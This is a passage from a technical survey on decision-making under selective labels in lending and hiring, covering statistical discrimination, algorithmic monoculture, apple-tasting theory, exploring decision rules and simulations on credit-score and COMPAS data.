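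The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The National Football League introduced it for senior jobs. An interview gives an underrated candidate the chance to show something that the formula missed, so the rule works well only if interviews are informative. But with two places on the shortlist, the rule sometimes excludes a majority candidate who was the second best, even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. In simulations of 1,000 hires, applying the rule to the first 100 and then dropping it gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

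Missing data can separate identical groups through differences in accuracy as well as through underestimation. *The feedback loop of statistical discrimination* models a firm that judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group, because old data lose their value. Two identical groups can then have permanently different hiring rates only because the firm started out better at evaluating one of them.

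### Jobs in which a clean record keeps others out

A gap between groups can last even when the employer's beliefs are correct. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer with one job and two workers, *a* and *b*, from different groups. Each worker is either good or bad at the job, and the employer can find out only by employing them. The employer correctly believes that *a* is very slightly more likely to be good, and so hires *a* first. The later effects of this choice depend on the kind of information the job reveals about the worker.

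In some jobs, such as sales of very large contracts or academic research, good workers occasionally have a conspicuous success and bad workers never do. While *a* has no success, the employer's opinion of *a* falls until it matches the employer's opinion of *b*, and the employer then treats the two equally. If *a* has a 51% chance of being good and *b* has a 50% chance, and good workers average one success a year, the opinions match after about two weeks. The advantage of going first is therefore small, and it vanishes as the groups become more alike. Bardhi and colleagues call this self-correcting.

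In other jobs, such as flying airliners or guarding prisoners, the news consists of failures. Each uneventful day makes *a* look better, so the employer keeps *a* until something goes wrong, which never happens if *a* is good. Worker *b* gets a chance only if *a* is bad, and only after *a*'s first failure. As the two groups become almost identical, *b*'s expected lifetime earnings as a fraction of *a*'s approach

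(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) · λ/(λ + *r*),

where *p*<sub>a</sub> is the chance that *a* is good, λ is the rate at which bad workers fail, and *r* is the rate at which everyone discounts the future. If *p*<sub>a</sub> is one half, bad workers fail once a year on average and *r* is 10% a year, *b* can expect 45% of what *a* earns. Even if every bad worker failed on the first day, *b* would get only half as much as *a*.

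This happens even though the employer in the model, unlike Komiyama and Noda's firms, already takes the future value of learning into account. Flexible wages do not help much. In a version with many employers and more workers than jobs, workers from *b*'s group can offer to work for less, but so can everyone else, and the order of hiring stays the same. The gap widens as jobs become scarcer. Hiding the workers' groups from the employer would equalize their prospects and cost the employer almost nothing, since the two are nearly equal to begin with.

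Lending resembles the second kind of job in that default is the event that stands out. But a bank with enough capital can lend to everyone above its cutoff, so one borrower's good repayment record does not keep another from getting a loan. Bardhi and colleagues' mechanism would matter for a lender that could make only a fixed number of loans.

### When people change in response

In all these models, the decision maker's choices don't affect the quality of the applicants. *Discrimination in labour markets*, by the consultancy Oxera, summarizes a model by Coate and Loury (1993) in which employers' decisions change how qualified applicants become. Employers believe that one group is less qualified, so they seldom give its members good jobs. The members know this and see less point in acquiring qualifications, which makes the belief true.

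Suppose a good job is worth an extra $20,000. If training raises one group's chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, training is worth $10,000 to each member, and anyone who can train for less than that will do so. If employers distrust the other group so much that training raises its members' chances by only 15 points, training is worth $3,000 to each of them, and far fewer of them will train.

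Exploratory loans can correct a bank's false belief about a group. In Coate and Loury's model, however, an employer who hires some members of the distrusted group at random will find that they really are less qualified, because they expected little reward for becoming qualified. To break this loop, employers would have to convince people in advance that qualifications will be rewarded. Hiring quotas may backfire, because people who expect jobs regardless of qualifications also have less reason to train. This loop can operate alongside the one that exploration corrects. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers in their own model could choose how much skill to acquire, underestimation would discourage the minority and make the losses worse.

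A decision can also change a person's prospects directly. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, build on a model by Liu and co-authors (2018) in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Say repayment adds 10 points and default takes away 15. A borrower's score then rises on average if the chance of repayment is above 60%. With the lender's cutoff at 70%, there are three kinds of applicant:

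| Chance of repayment | Average effect of a loan on the lender | Average effect on the applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | Gain | Rise |
| 60% to 70% | Loss | Rise |
| Below 60% | Loss | Fall |

If one group's members repay at 80%, their scores rise by 5 points per loan on average. If another group's members would repay at 65%, the lender refuses them and their scores don't change, although a loan would have raised their scores by 1.25 points on average. The gap between the groups' scores grows even though the lender correctly predicted everyone's chance of repaying.

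Forcing the lender to accept both groups at equal rates can do harm, because it may have to lend to people below 60%, whose scores then fall. Jabbari and Wang report that Liu and co-authors found such rules sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off than plain profit-seeking would. Similarly, exploratory loans made just below the cutoff tend to help the borrower, while those made far below it hurt both borrower and lender. Jabbari and Wang instead require the groups' average scores to end up close together. They prove that in a single round this can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, a lender can close the gap at a low cost by investing in people whose scores are likely to rise, because those borrowers eventually become profitable. All of this assumes that the lender knows the chance of repayment at every score,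 but a lender with selective labels doesn't know it for scores below its cutoff.

### Whether a competitor will try the people others refuse

If a bank wrongly refuses good borrowers, another bank could profit by lending to them. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) recounts how Arrow made a similar argument against Becker's theory that some employers simply dislike hiring Black workers. Arrow objected that firms without the prejudice should earn more and eventually take over the market. In later models, prejudiced firms can survive because looking for a job takes time. If some employers will not hire Black workers, those workers accept lower offers elsewhere, so even unprejudiced firms pay them less.

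Competition is more promising against honest mistakes, if the mistakes are independent. The bank that judges a group by ten loans wrongly abandons good borrowers 12% of the time. If five banks each make ten loans and decide separately, the chance that all five abandon the group is about one in 39,000. If they pool their fifty loans and apply the same cutoff, each bank's chance of error falls to 3%, but they all make the same decision, so the chance that all five abandon the group is also 3%.

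A rival bank still has reasons not to lend to people the first bank refused. The first bank may have had good reasons that are not in the data. And if loan outcomes become public, the rival bears any losses from testing these borrowers while its competitors learn from the results for free. Bardhi and colleagues find that firms in their model experiment too little for this reason.

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested how sharing results affects hiring in a game where ten managers repeatedly hired from ten equally productive groups. The managers were simulations that followed a standard exploration method, the language model GPT-4o, or human participants, of whom there were 2,000. When the simulated managers learned alone, each group got about 10% of the hires. When they saw each other's results, more than half the hires went to a few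 groups, and some groups got less than 1%. GPT-4o managers who shared results made about 80% of their hires from one group. When human participants shared results, a single group received more than half of the final hires in over 78% of games. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, added hiring professionals and found the same pattern.

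Sharing did not hurt the managers when every group was equally good, and when one group really was better, it helped them find that group sooner. It did hurt the groups that had been passed over early by chance. The evenness among isolated managers probably arose partly because they settled on different groups. In the same way, separate lenders would protect a borrower whom one of them had misjudged.

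### When everyone uses the same model

That protection disappears if all lenders buy the same model and use the same cutoff, because they all refuse the same people. The credit bureau then has no loans to those people from other lenders on record, so no lender has repayment data that could reveal the model's mistake.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many firms algorithmic monoculture. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than if each used its own, less accurate method. The 2025 paper examines how competition might counteract this effect. When firms all interview the same top scorers, they compete to hire them, so each firm has a reason to interview applicants with lower scores.

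In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is overblown. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even a candidate ranked second by all ninety algorithms could go without a job, because each firm may have a different first choice. They say a shared cutoff excludes more people than varied cutoffs only because that comparison implicitly assumes there are more jobs when algorithms vary.

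This reply is strong for hiring, where the number of vacancies is roughly fixed. It is weaker for lending, where a bank can make another loan whenever it expects a profit, so using different models can increase the number of loans. The reply also concerns only how many people miss out at any one time, and doesn't address the worry that nobody learns whether the model was right about those people.

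The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). They obtained about 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If every application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected all ten times. This comparison is rough, since positions differ and people choose where to apply, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance predicts.

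Most of the models differed, and only 42 served more than one company. Most applicants applied for just one position. But the models shared inputs. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect a person's applications to several employers. Each model learned to distinguish a position's current employees from random people in the vendor's database, so its training data didn't show how the applicants an employer had rejected would have performed.

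Some of the repeated rejections may have been correct, because a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones. But Bommasani and colleagues calculated that every applicant would have received at least one recommendation by applying for all the positions. They estimate that applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, and found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the experiment's researchers wrote the applications, so the applicants probably differed from one another much less than real ones do.

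Hedden and Raghavan do accept the objection that matters most for selective labels, which is that a single algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates, while a variety of algorithms gives unfamiliar ones more chances to be tried. They show that a vendor could recover this benefit by combining many different algorithms into one system, which can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. They consider it unclear whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

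## Decision rules that explore, and what they cost in theory

A lender that cannot count on rivals to lend to the people it refuses has to lend to some of them itself. The oldest theory of how many to try is the apple tasting model, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first presented in a 1992 conference paper, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and developed in *Apple Tasting* (2000). Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

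### From ordinary learning to apple tasting

In the basic version, a fixed rule unknown to the learner connects appearance with quality, so apples that look alike are all good or all rotten. If the learner found out about every apple, including the discarded ones, this would be an ordinary learning problem. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert any deterministic method for the ordinary problem into a randomized method for apple tasting. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Apple Tasting*, report the guarantee. Suppose the ordinary method tastes at most *M*<sub>+</sub> rotten apples and discards at most *M*<sub>−</sub> good ones. Over *T* apples, the converted method makes on average at most

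*M*<sub>+</sub> + 2√(*T* · *M*<sub>−</sub>)

mistakes.

A simple procedure achieves this bound. When the ordinary method recommends accepting an applicant, the lender accepts. When it recommends rejection, the lender still accepts with a small probability *q*. The method learns only from the outcomes that the lender sees. It wrongly recommends accepting at most *M*<sub>+</sub> applicants. The random acceptances add at most *qT* bad applicants on average. When the method wrongly recommends rejection, the lender finds out only with probability *q*, so it turns away up to 1/*q* good applicants on average before the method corrects each error, or *M*<sub>−</sub>/*q* in all. The sum of *qT* and *M*<sub>−</sub>/*q* is smallest at *q* = √(*M*<sub>−</sub>/*T*), where each term equals √(*T* · *M*<sub>−</sub>).

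If *M*<sub>+</sub> is 5, *M*<sub>−</sub> is 4 and the lender expects 10,000 applicants, the best lottery accepts 2% of those the method would reject. The lender then makes at most 405 mistakes on average, about 4% of its decisions. With a million applicants, the best lottery accepts 0.2%, and the lender makes at most 4,005 mistakes on average, about 0.4% of its decisions. So a lender that expects more applicants should accept a smaller share of those the method would reject, even though that means accepting more of them in total.

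Raman and colleagues proved that, with selective labels, the best achievable number of mistakes either stays constant as *T* grows, grows with √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. Growth with √*T* never occurs when the learner sees every outcome. It arises here because it is much harder to find a rare good applicant among bad ones than a rare bad applicant among good ones. Suppose every type of applicant repays except one, and the lender does not know which. It can accept everyone until somebody defaults, then reject that type, making only one mistake. Now suppose only one type repays, out of an unlimited number. A lender who saw every outcome would again make one mistake, because the first good applicant it rejected would reveal which type repays. With selective labels, a lender who rejects every unfamiliar type never finds the good one, while a lender who tries them all loses money on nearly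 every loan. Even with the best compromise, mistakes grow with √*T*.

If the lender can list a finite number of possible rules, one of which must be true, it doesn't need a lottery. It accepts any applicant whom at least one rule consistent with past loan outcomes would accept. It then never rejects a good applicant, and each bad loan eliminates at least one rule. With 20 possible rules, it makes at most 19 bad loans, however many people apply.

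Among real applicants who look alike, some repay and others default. Helmbold and colleagues left open whether their results extend to such noisy outcomes, and Raman and colleagues showed that they do. Regret, measured against the best rule on the learner's list, still grows roughly with √*T*, so the average regret per applicant shrinks toward zero. But apple tasting counts both kinds of mistake equally, while a lender with a cutoff of 0.7 loses more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan.

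### Correcting for unequal chances of acceptance

Kilbertus and colleagues begin with the crudest exploring rule, which accepts each applicant on the toss of a fair coin. The accepted people are a representative sample of all applicants, but the lender takes heavy losses, and a court using this rule would release defendants at random. By their Proposition 4, any exploring rule yields enough data, so this much randomness is unnecessary.

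The first part of the proof shows that inverse propensity weighting can recover the true payoff of any rule from data collected under a rule that explores. The second part constructs a sequence of rules that accept everyone the best rule would accept, and everyone else with probability 1/*n*. As *n* grows, the loss from accepting those other people shrinks toward zero, and the payoff approaches that of the best rule. The sequence never reaches it, because the best rule is a hard cutoff and so does not explore.

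The three types of applicants from the earlier example show how the weighting works. Types A, B and C repay 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, and the cutoff is 0.7. A bank that accepted only type A could not tell four rules apart. Suppose it now gets 1,000 applicants of each type and accepts all of type A, plus a random tenth each of types B and C. On average, its 1,000 loans to type A earn 200 units, its 100 loans to type B earn 10, and its 100 loans to type C lose 20. Each loan to type B or C stands for ten applicants, so the bank multiplies those results by ten.

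| The new rule accepts | Weighted total | Estimated payoff per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 200 | 0.067 |
| A and B | 200 + 100 | 0.100 |
| A and C | 200 − 200 | 0.000 |
| A, B and C | 200 + 100 − 200 | 0.033 |

The estimates now equal the true payoffs. The trial loans cost the bank 10 units net, and what it learned is worth 100 units for every later 3,000 applicants. (Kilbertus and colleagues' printed formula averages over accepted people instead of all applicants. This multiplies every rule's payoff by the same constant, here 2.5, so the ranking by payoff stays the same.)

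These are averages, and small lotteries give unreliable estimates. If the bank accepted only 1% of type B applicants, it would have ten loans, each representing a hundred applicants. Its chance of misjudging a good group would be 12%, the same as for the bank that stopped after ten loans. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention several fixes from related fields. One is to cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but biased. Another, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's errors.

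### The semi-logistic rule

Kilbertus and colleagues propose two practical rules that explore. In both, each applicant's score is a weighted sum of features, and the cutoff is zero. The logistic rule accepts an applicant with score *s* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), which is 50% at a score of 0, 88% at 2 and 12% at −2. It therefore rejects some people whom the lender expects to repay. Kilbertus and colleagues think the lender may find these rejections wasteful and the applicants may contest them.

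The semi-logistic rule avoids this by accepting everyone with a score of zero or more. Below zero it uses the same formula as the logistic rule, so it accepts 27% of people at −1, 12% at −2 and 2% at −4. Every applicant has some chance of being accepted, but one just below the cutoff has about half the chance of one just above it.

The lender chooses the weights to raise its payoff, not to predict repayment as accurately as possible. It applies the current rule to one batch of applicants, then uses inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a small change in each weight would change the payoff. It adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the payoff and repeats the process with the next batch. If the weights grow as learning continues, scores spread out and the acceptance chances below the cutoff shrink. Until then, an applicant with a true repayment chance of 0.6 who gets a loan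 27% of the time costs the lender 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.027 units, on average.

If the lender accepts every *n*th applicant below the cutoff instead of holding a lottery, the weights work as before, provided that a person's place in the sequence is unrelated to repayment. That condition could fail if a broker who knew the count sent a weak applicant at the right moment, or if a lender made one trial loan every Monday and Monday's applicants were unusual. Chase and Mehalel (2024) gave the first widely applicable method for apple tasting without randomness in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. They proved that when a fixed rule determines every outcome, a deterministic method can learn whatever a randomized one can, though its guarantee is slightly weaker in general. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner who also picks the order of the cases, like a bank that can choose which applications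 to decide first.

### Choosing whom to try

A lottery with the same odds for everyone doesn't account for how much the lender already knows about each group. A bank with a repayment-rate cutoff of 0.7 might have one group in which six of ten borrowers have repaid and another in which sixty of a hundred have. It would reject both groups because their repayment rate is 0.6, but it knows far less about the first.

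To measure this, suppose the bank considered every repayment rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before its first loan. This assumption, a uniform prior, has the same effect as adding one repaid loan and one default to the record. The expected repayment rate is then 7/12, or 58%, for the first group and 61/102, or 60%, for the second. The chance that the true rate exceeds 70% is about 21% for the first group and about 1.5% for the second.

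The bank can accept **a fixed share**, say 5%, of the applicants it would otherwise reject. This is easy to run, and it gives each applicant a known probability of acceptance, which inverse propensity weighting needs. But if these applicants repay half the time on average, each trial loan loses an average of 0.2 units, so a bank that would otherwise reject 1,000 people a month loses 10 units a month for as long as it keeps the 5% share. It can lower the share over time, or set it by the number of applicants it expects, as in apple tasting.

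**Upper confidence bounds.** The bank judges each group by the highest repayment rate that is plausible given its record. If "plausible" means a 95% chance that the true rate is no higher, the limit is about 80% for a group that repaid six of ten loans and 68% for one that repaid sixty of a hundred. Only the first limit is above the cutoff, so the bank lends to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Standard versions slowly raise the required confidence, so a rejected group eventually gets another trial. Their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, provided no group lies exactly at the cutoff. If the confidence stays at 95%, an unlucky run can permanently exclude a good group. Because the rule accepts either everyone in a group or nobody, it provides no data on the people it rejects for reweighting to use.

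**Thompson sampling.** For each applicant, the bank draws a repayment rate at random, with plausible rates more likely to come up, and accepts if the draw is at least 70%. Each group's acceptance rate thus equals the chance that the group is profitable, 21% for the first group and 1.5% for the second. The lottery fades by itself as evidence accumulates. But the bank also rejects people from groups that look good. If eight of ten borrowers have repaid, it still refuses 31% of the group, which raises the same objection as the logistic rule. (*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) applies Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty by such plausible rates, to the apple-tasting problem.)

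**A band below the cutoff.** Yang and co-authors (2022) limit exploration to people whose scores lie between the cutoff and a lower bound, and they adjust both limits as data come in. Suppose the bank accepts a fifth of applicants with predicted rates between 55% and 70%. Each of these loans loses at most 0.15 if the predictions are right. But if past prejudice has pushed a good group's prediction down to 40%, the group gets no loans until new data lower the bound or raise the prediction enough to include it.

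**Optimistic pseudo-labels.** The bank can calculate a confidence limit for a single group from two numbers, but no such simple formula exists for a neural network with many features. Pacchiano and co-authors (2021) therefore add the applicants awaiting a decision to the training data as if they had already repaid, retrain the model, and accept those the retrained model favors. Afterward, they keep only real outcomes in the data. Suppose the model only computes each group's repayment rate. Ten pretended repayments raise the first group's rate from 60% to 80%, which is enough for acceptance, but the second group's only to 64%. The first group would need four pretended repayments to be accepted, and the second would need 34.

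| Method | Accepted after 6 of 10 repaid | Accepted after 60 of 100 repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound (95%) | All | None |
| Thompson sampling | 21% | 1.5% |
| Band from 55% to 70%, one in five | 20% | 20% |
| Pseudo-labels, ten applicants at a time | All | None |

The fixed share and the band keep paying to test the second group, although the bank already has good evidence against lending to it. The other three methods concentrate their trials where the bank is uncertain, so they cost less if the bank measures its own uncertainty accurately. But a model can be confidently wrong about a group, for instance because it extends a curve fitted to borrowers of another kind. These three methods would then give the group few trials, a weakness the fixed share does not have.

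### The best cutoff starts lenient

These methods are recipes with good long-run guarantees. Wei instead worked out the best possible rule for a simple case, in which applicants differ in no recorded feature and the lender discounts later payoffs. Let *n* be the number of past outcomes, including those the prior stands for, *p̂* the expected repayment rate, *c* the break-even point and γ the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. The value of the lender's position is

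*V*(*n*, *p̂*) = max{ *p̂* − *c* + γ[ *p̂* · *V*(after a repayment) + (1 − *p̂*) · *V*(after a default) ], 0 }.

The term *p̂* − *c* is the expected payoff of the next loan. The square brackets contain the average value of the lender's position after it learns the outcome, and the final 0 is the value of never lending again. The lender should make the loan whenever the first expression in the braces is positive.

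The value of future lending is never negative, because the lender can always stop. Lending may therefore be worthwhile even when *p̂* is somewhat below *c*. Wei proved that the best rule is a cutoff on *p̂* that starts below *c* and, as outcomes accumulate, rises toward *c* or at least never falls. When the record is short, one more repayment or default changes the estimate a lot and may change later decisions. This effect shrinks almost to nothing as the record grows, so the lender eventually has little to gain from a loan that looks unprofitable.

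The best rule in this model is deterministic at every step. An unlucky lender that follows it can still stop lending to a good group forever, as Rothschild's seller could settle on the wrong price, but it will have spent the right amount on avoiding this. Wei also considered a lender that weighs all future applicants equally and maximizes its average payoff over an infinite future. The best rule then always keeps some chance of acceptance, because any finite cost of learning has no effect on that average. This result gives little practical guidance because it does not determine how large that chance should be.

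A moving cutoff treats applicants with the same features differently depending on when they apply, which Wei calls "sequence unfairness". Early applicants get the benefit of the doubt, and later ones may not.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows how fast the cutoff tightens and extends the rule to applicants with recorded features. If there are finitely many combinations of features, the lender runs a separate moving cutoff for each. Otherwise, the lender predicts the repayment rate with a model, refits the model on random resamples of the data to see how much the prediction varies, and uses that variation in place of *n*.

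### When another loan is worth making

The bank in the earlier example has seen six of ten loans repaid. It expects the next borrower to repay with a probability of 7/12, so the next loan loses 0.70 − 0.58, or about 0.12 units, on average. But there is a 21% chance that the group's true repayment rate is above the 70% needed to break even. Knowing the true rate would be worth about 0.014 units for each later applicant, averaged over all the rates the bank considers possible. Even if a single loan revealed the true rate exactly, the bank would need nine more applicants to recover the 0.12 units.

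The bank learns much less than that from one loan. Suppose it makes up to ten more loans but stops at the second default. If it gets through all ten with at most one default, it lends to everyone in the group from then on. On average, the trial lasts about five loans and loses 0.39 units. The group has about a 9% chance of passing. If it passes, its expected repayment rate is 73% with one default and 77% with none. Averaged over passing and failing, the plan earns 0.0036 units for each applicant after the tenth.

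| Applicants still to come | Expected gain from the plan (units) |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.36 |
| 50 | −0.25 |
| 120 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 35.4 |

The plan breaks even at about 120 applicants. A bank that followed the best rule, calculated by Wei's method for the same number of applicants, would do at least as well and might break even sooner. The ten-loan trial is too strict when many more applicants are expected. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, there is only a 38% chance that at least nine of ten borrowers will repay, so the trial usually rejects a good group. A bank that expects thousands more applicants should allow more defaults before it stops lending to the group.

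Exploration is harder to justify when the bank has a longer record. If 69 of 118 borrowers had repaid, the expected repayment rate would again be 58%, but the chance that the true rate exceeds 70% would be about 0.4% instead of 21%. Even if one loan could reveal the true rate, the bank would need more than 2,000 later applicants to justify making that loan.

These calculations include only the bank's payoff. On that basis, testing a group with 1,000 future applicants is worthwhile and testing one with 50 is not, even though both have the same record and the smaller group may be just as good. A profit-seeking bank that explores optimally will therefore leave mistakes about small groups uncorrected more often than mistakes about large ones. Testing the smaller group could become worthwhile if the bank also counted the benefit of a loan to a good borrower, or if other lenders could learn from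 the trial and shared its cost.

### Keeping the cutoff and preparing for the worst

A lender may refuse to make any loan it expects to lose money on. For this case, Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that keeps a deterministic cutoff and changes how the lender trains its model. They study performative prediction, in which using the model changes the population it is applied to, for example because a loan changes a borrower's later credit score. The lender wants a stable model, one that best fits the population that results from its use. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining finds such a model if the population does not react too strongly and the lender sees every outcome.

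Valdrighi and colleagues first show that this fails with selective labels, even when people do not react. In their counterexample, everyone would repay. Each person has a single feature *x*, which is −1 for nine tenths of them and 1 for the rest. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and some maximum *B*, predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ*x*</sup>), and accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If the lender saw every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance and accepts them all. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only people with *x* = 1. They all repay, so the fit to the data improves as θ rises, and retraining pushes θ up to *B*. If *B* is 5, the model ends up giving the other nine tenths a 0.7% chance of repaying, although they all would. The example depends on a poorly specified model, which has no intercept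 and so cannot predict that everybody repays.

The remedy uses the features of rejected applicants. For each of them, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment. In training, the lender measures the model's error against actual outcomes for accepted applicants and against whichever limit gives the larger error for rejected ones. It smooths the measure for rejected applicants slightly to keep the calculation manageable.

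The limits come from an assumption about how quickly repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one. Suppose borrowers with a credit score of 680 repay at 85%, and the rate can change by at most a quarter of a percentage point for each point of score. Then applicants at 640 must repay at a rate between 75% and 95%, and those at 600 at between 65% and 100%. This assumption rules out the sudden drop to 50% below 660 in the earlier example. To allow for such a drop, a lender would have to assume a much larger maximum change per point, and the limits would soon widen until they no longer excluded any repayment rate.

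Valdrighi and colleagues prove a bound on how far one round of this training can land from the model that the lender would get if it saw every outcome. For logistic regression, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

(2 · *L*<sub>x</sub> · *R* / *m*) · E[ (1 − *O*) · distance to the nearest accepted applicant ].

*L*<sub>x</sub> is the constant that limits how fast repayment can change, *R* is the maximum length of the feature list, and *m* measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. *O* is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, so only the rejected contribute to the average. The guarantee is strong when the lender rejects few people and when those it rejects resemble people it has accepted before. Over many rounds, the distance from the stable model can grow to the one-round bound divided by 1 − η, where η is below 1 and is larger when the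 population reacts more strongly. If η is one half, the long-run bound is twice the one-round bound. The proof shows only that the method stays within this distance, not that it settles down.

The bound applies to the model's weights and does not limit wrong rejections. When the lender knows nothing about a kind of applicant, the limits are 0 and 100%, and the safest prediction is 50%, so a lender with a 70% cutoff would keep rejecting these applicants.

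Valdrighi and colleagues tested the worst-case method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Scores rose or fell after each round depending on the applicant's chance of repayment and the model's prediction. The lender accepted anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 50% and was penalized for scoring Black and white applicants differently on average. The method performed almost as well as a lender that saw every outcome, and it came closer to the stable model than any of the alternatives. Adding data from the three latest rounds to ordinary retraining barely helped, because those data also lacked rejected applicants. The doubly robust estimator performed poorly, probably because it needs every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

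Another method fills in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions and retrains. In two versions of the simulation with stronger reactions, it matched the fully informed lender's performance even though its weights were further from the stable model, so being closest to the stable weights did not always mean better predictions. The simulation was also an easier test than a lender would face if it had shut out a large group of good borrowers. By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%, far below the cutoff, so most of those applicants were probably bad risks.

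The method's main weakness is the constant *L*<sub>x</sub>. Valdrighi and colleagues knew its true value, 0.15, in their simulation, but they acknowledge that a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn it from accepted applicants alone. An expert could supply a cautious upper limit. Performance hardly changed when they set the constant 50% too high or too low. However, with a value that is too low, the true repayment rate can fall outside the method's limits, and the guarantee no longer holds.

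A lender without an expert's limit on the constant has to estimate it from people accepted at random, which means exploring before it can use a method meant to avoid exploration. With 200 such people, the cautious estimate averaged 0.46, about three times the true value. It fell to 0.29 with 2,000 people and 0.21 with 10,000. Using the estimate from 2,000 people, the method predicted almost as well as with the true constant, though its weights were further from those of the stable model.

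## Simulations and replayed datasets

A researcher who already knows every applicant's outcome can test a decision rule without lending any money. The applicants may be simulated or come from a historical dataset of real people. The researcher hides the outcomes, applies the rule to each applicant, and reveals an outcome only when the rule accepts. Unlike a real lender, the researcher can also look up the outcomes of rejected applicants, and so can count wrong rejections and calculate the cost of exploration.

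### Artificial applicants and a strict start

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that knows its applicants' credit scores but not how repayment depends on them. Each run had 10,000 applicants, 80% white and 20% Black, with scores drawn from each group's distribution of FICO scores, the standard credit score in the US. The bank first lent to everyone above a starting cutoff, which ranged from 500 to 800 across runs. It then fitted a logistic regression to the repayment records and switched to lending to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was above 70%. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the payoff of this second rule on a million applicants.

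With a starting cutoff of 650 or more, the learned rule was almost useless, and more data would not have helped. Some lower starting cutoffs led to nearly the best possible payoff, with a smaller gap between the groups' acceptance rates than under the most profitable rule. The almost useless rules accepted both groups at equal rates, but so does any rule that accepts everyone or nobody. Equal acceptance rates are therefore not evidence that a model has learned who repays.

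The bank refits its model only once in this experiment, so the results show how badly a model can extrapolate from safe borrowers but not how long the damage lasts. Further refits could have corrected a rule that was too lenient, but not one that was too strict.

Two further experiments ran for 200 rounds of retraining on artificial applicants with a single score. In the first, the chance of success rose steadily with the score, so one cutoff was best. A bank that always applied a fixed cutoff to its latest predictions still got stuck at a score cutoff above the best one. Its model fitted the high scorers well but never received data on the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues' exploring rules, which give people below the cutoff some chance of acceptance, found the best cutoff. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates was wider under the bank's rule than under the best rule, while under the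 exploring rules it was about the same as under the best rule or narrower.

In the second experiment, as scores increased, the chance of success rose above the break-even point, dipped below it, and rose again. The fixed-cutoff bank settled at a score of about 5 and never learned about the good applicants whose scores were lower than the dip. Banks that explored lent to these applicants and earned more, but here the gap between groups also widened. The groups' average scores were 1.5 and −1.5, with a standard deviation of 3.5. At a cutoff of 5, about 16% of one group and 3% of the other qualify. If the cutoff fell to 0, 67% and 33% would qualify, so both groups would get many more loans, even though the gap would grow from 13 to 33 percentage points.

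### Releasing defendants from an old file

The same researchers also replayed real records that the news organization ProPublica had compiled on people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The records included whether police rearrested each person within two years. In each of 200 rounds, the researchers used the rules to choose whom to release from a fresh draw of 4,096 people, and revealed the rearrest records only of those released. The break-even point for release was a 60% chance of success.

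The exploring rules started slightly behind the fixed cutoff but were ahead in total after about round 100. They also had a smaller gap in release rates between white defendants and everyone else. Kilbertus and colleagues report only the size of the gap, so their results don't show how much of the narrowing came from releasing more of the disadvantaged group. Adding a penalty for unequal release rates could close the gap completely, but it reduced the payoff somewhat.

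A hundred rounds is more than 400,000 decisions, far more than the number of people in the file, so the same people came up repeatedly. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, put the turning point at round 50. Both figures may be right, because a rule that falls behind at first has to earn more per round for some time before its total payoff catches up.

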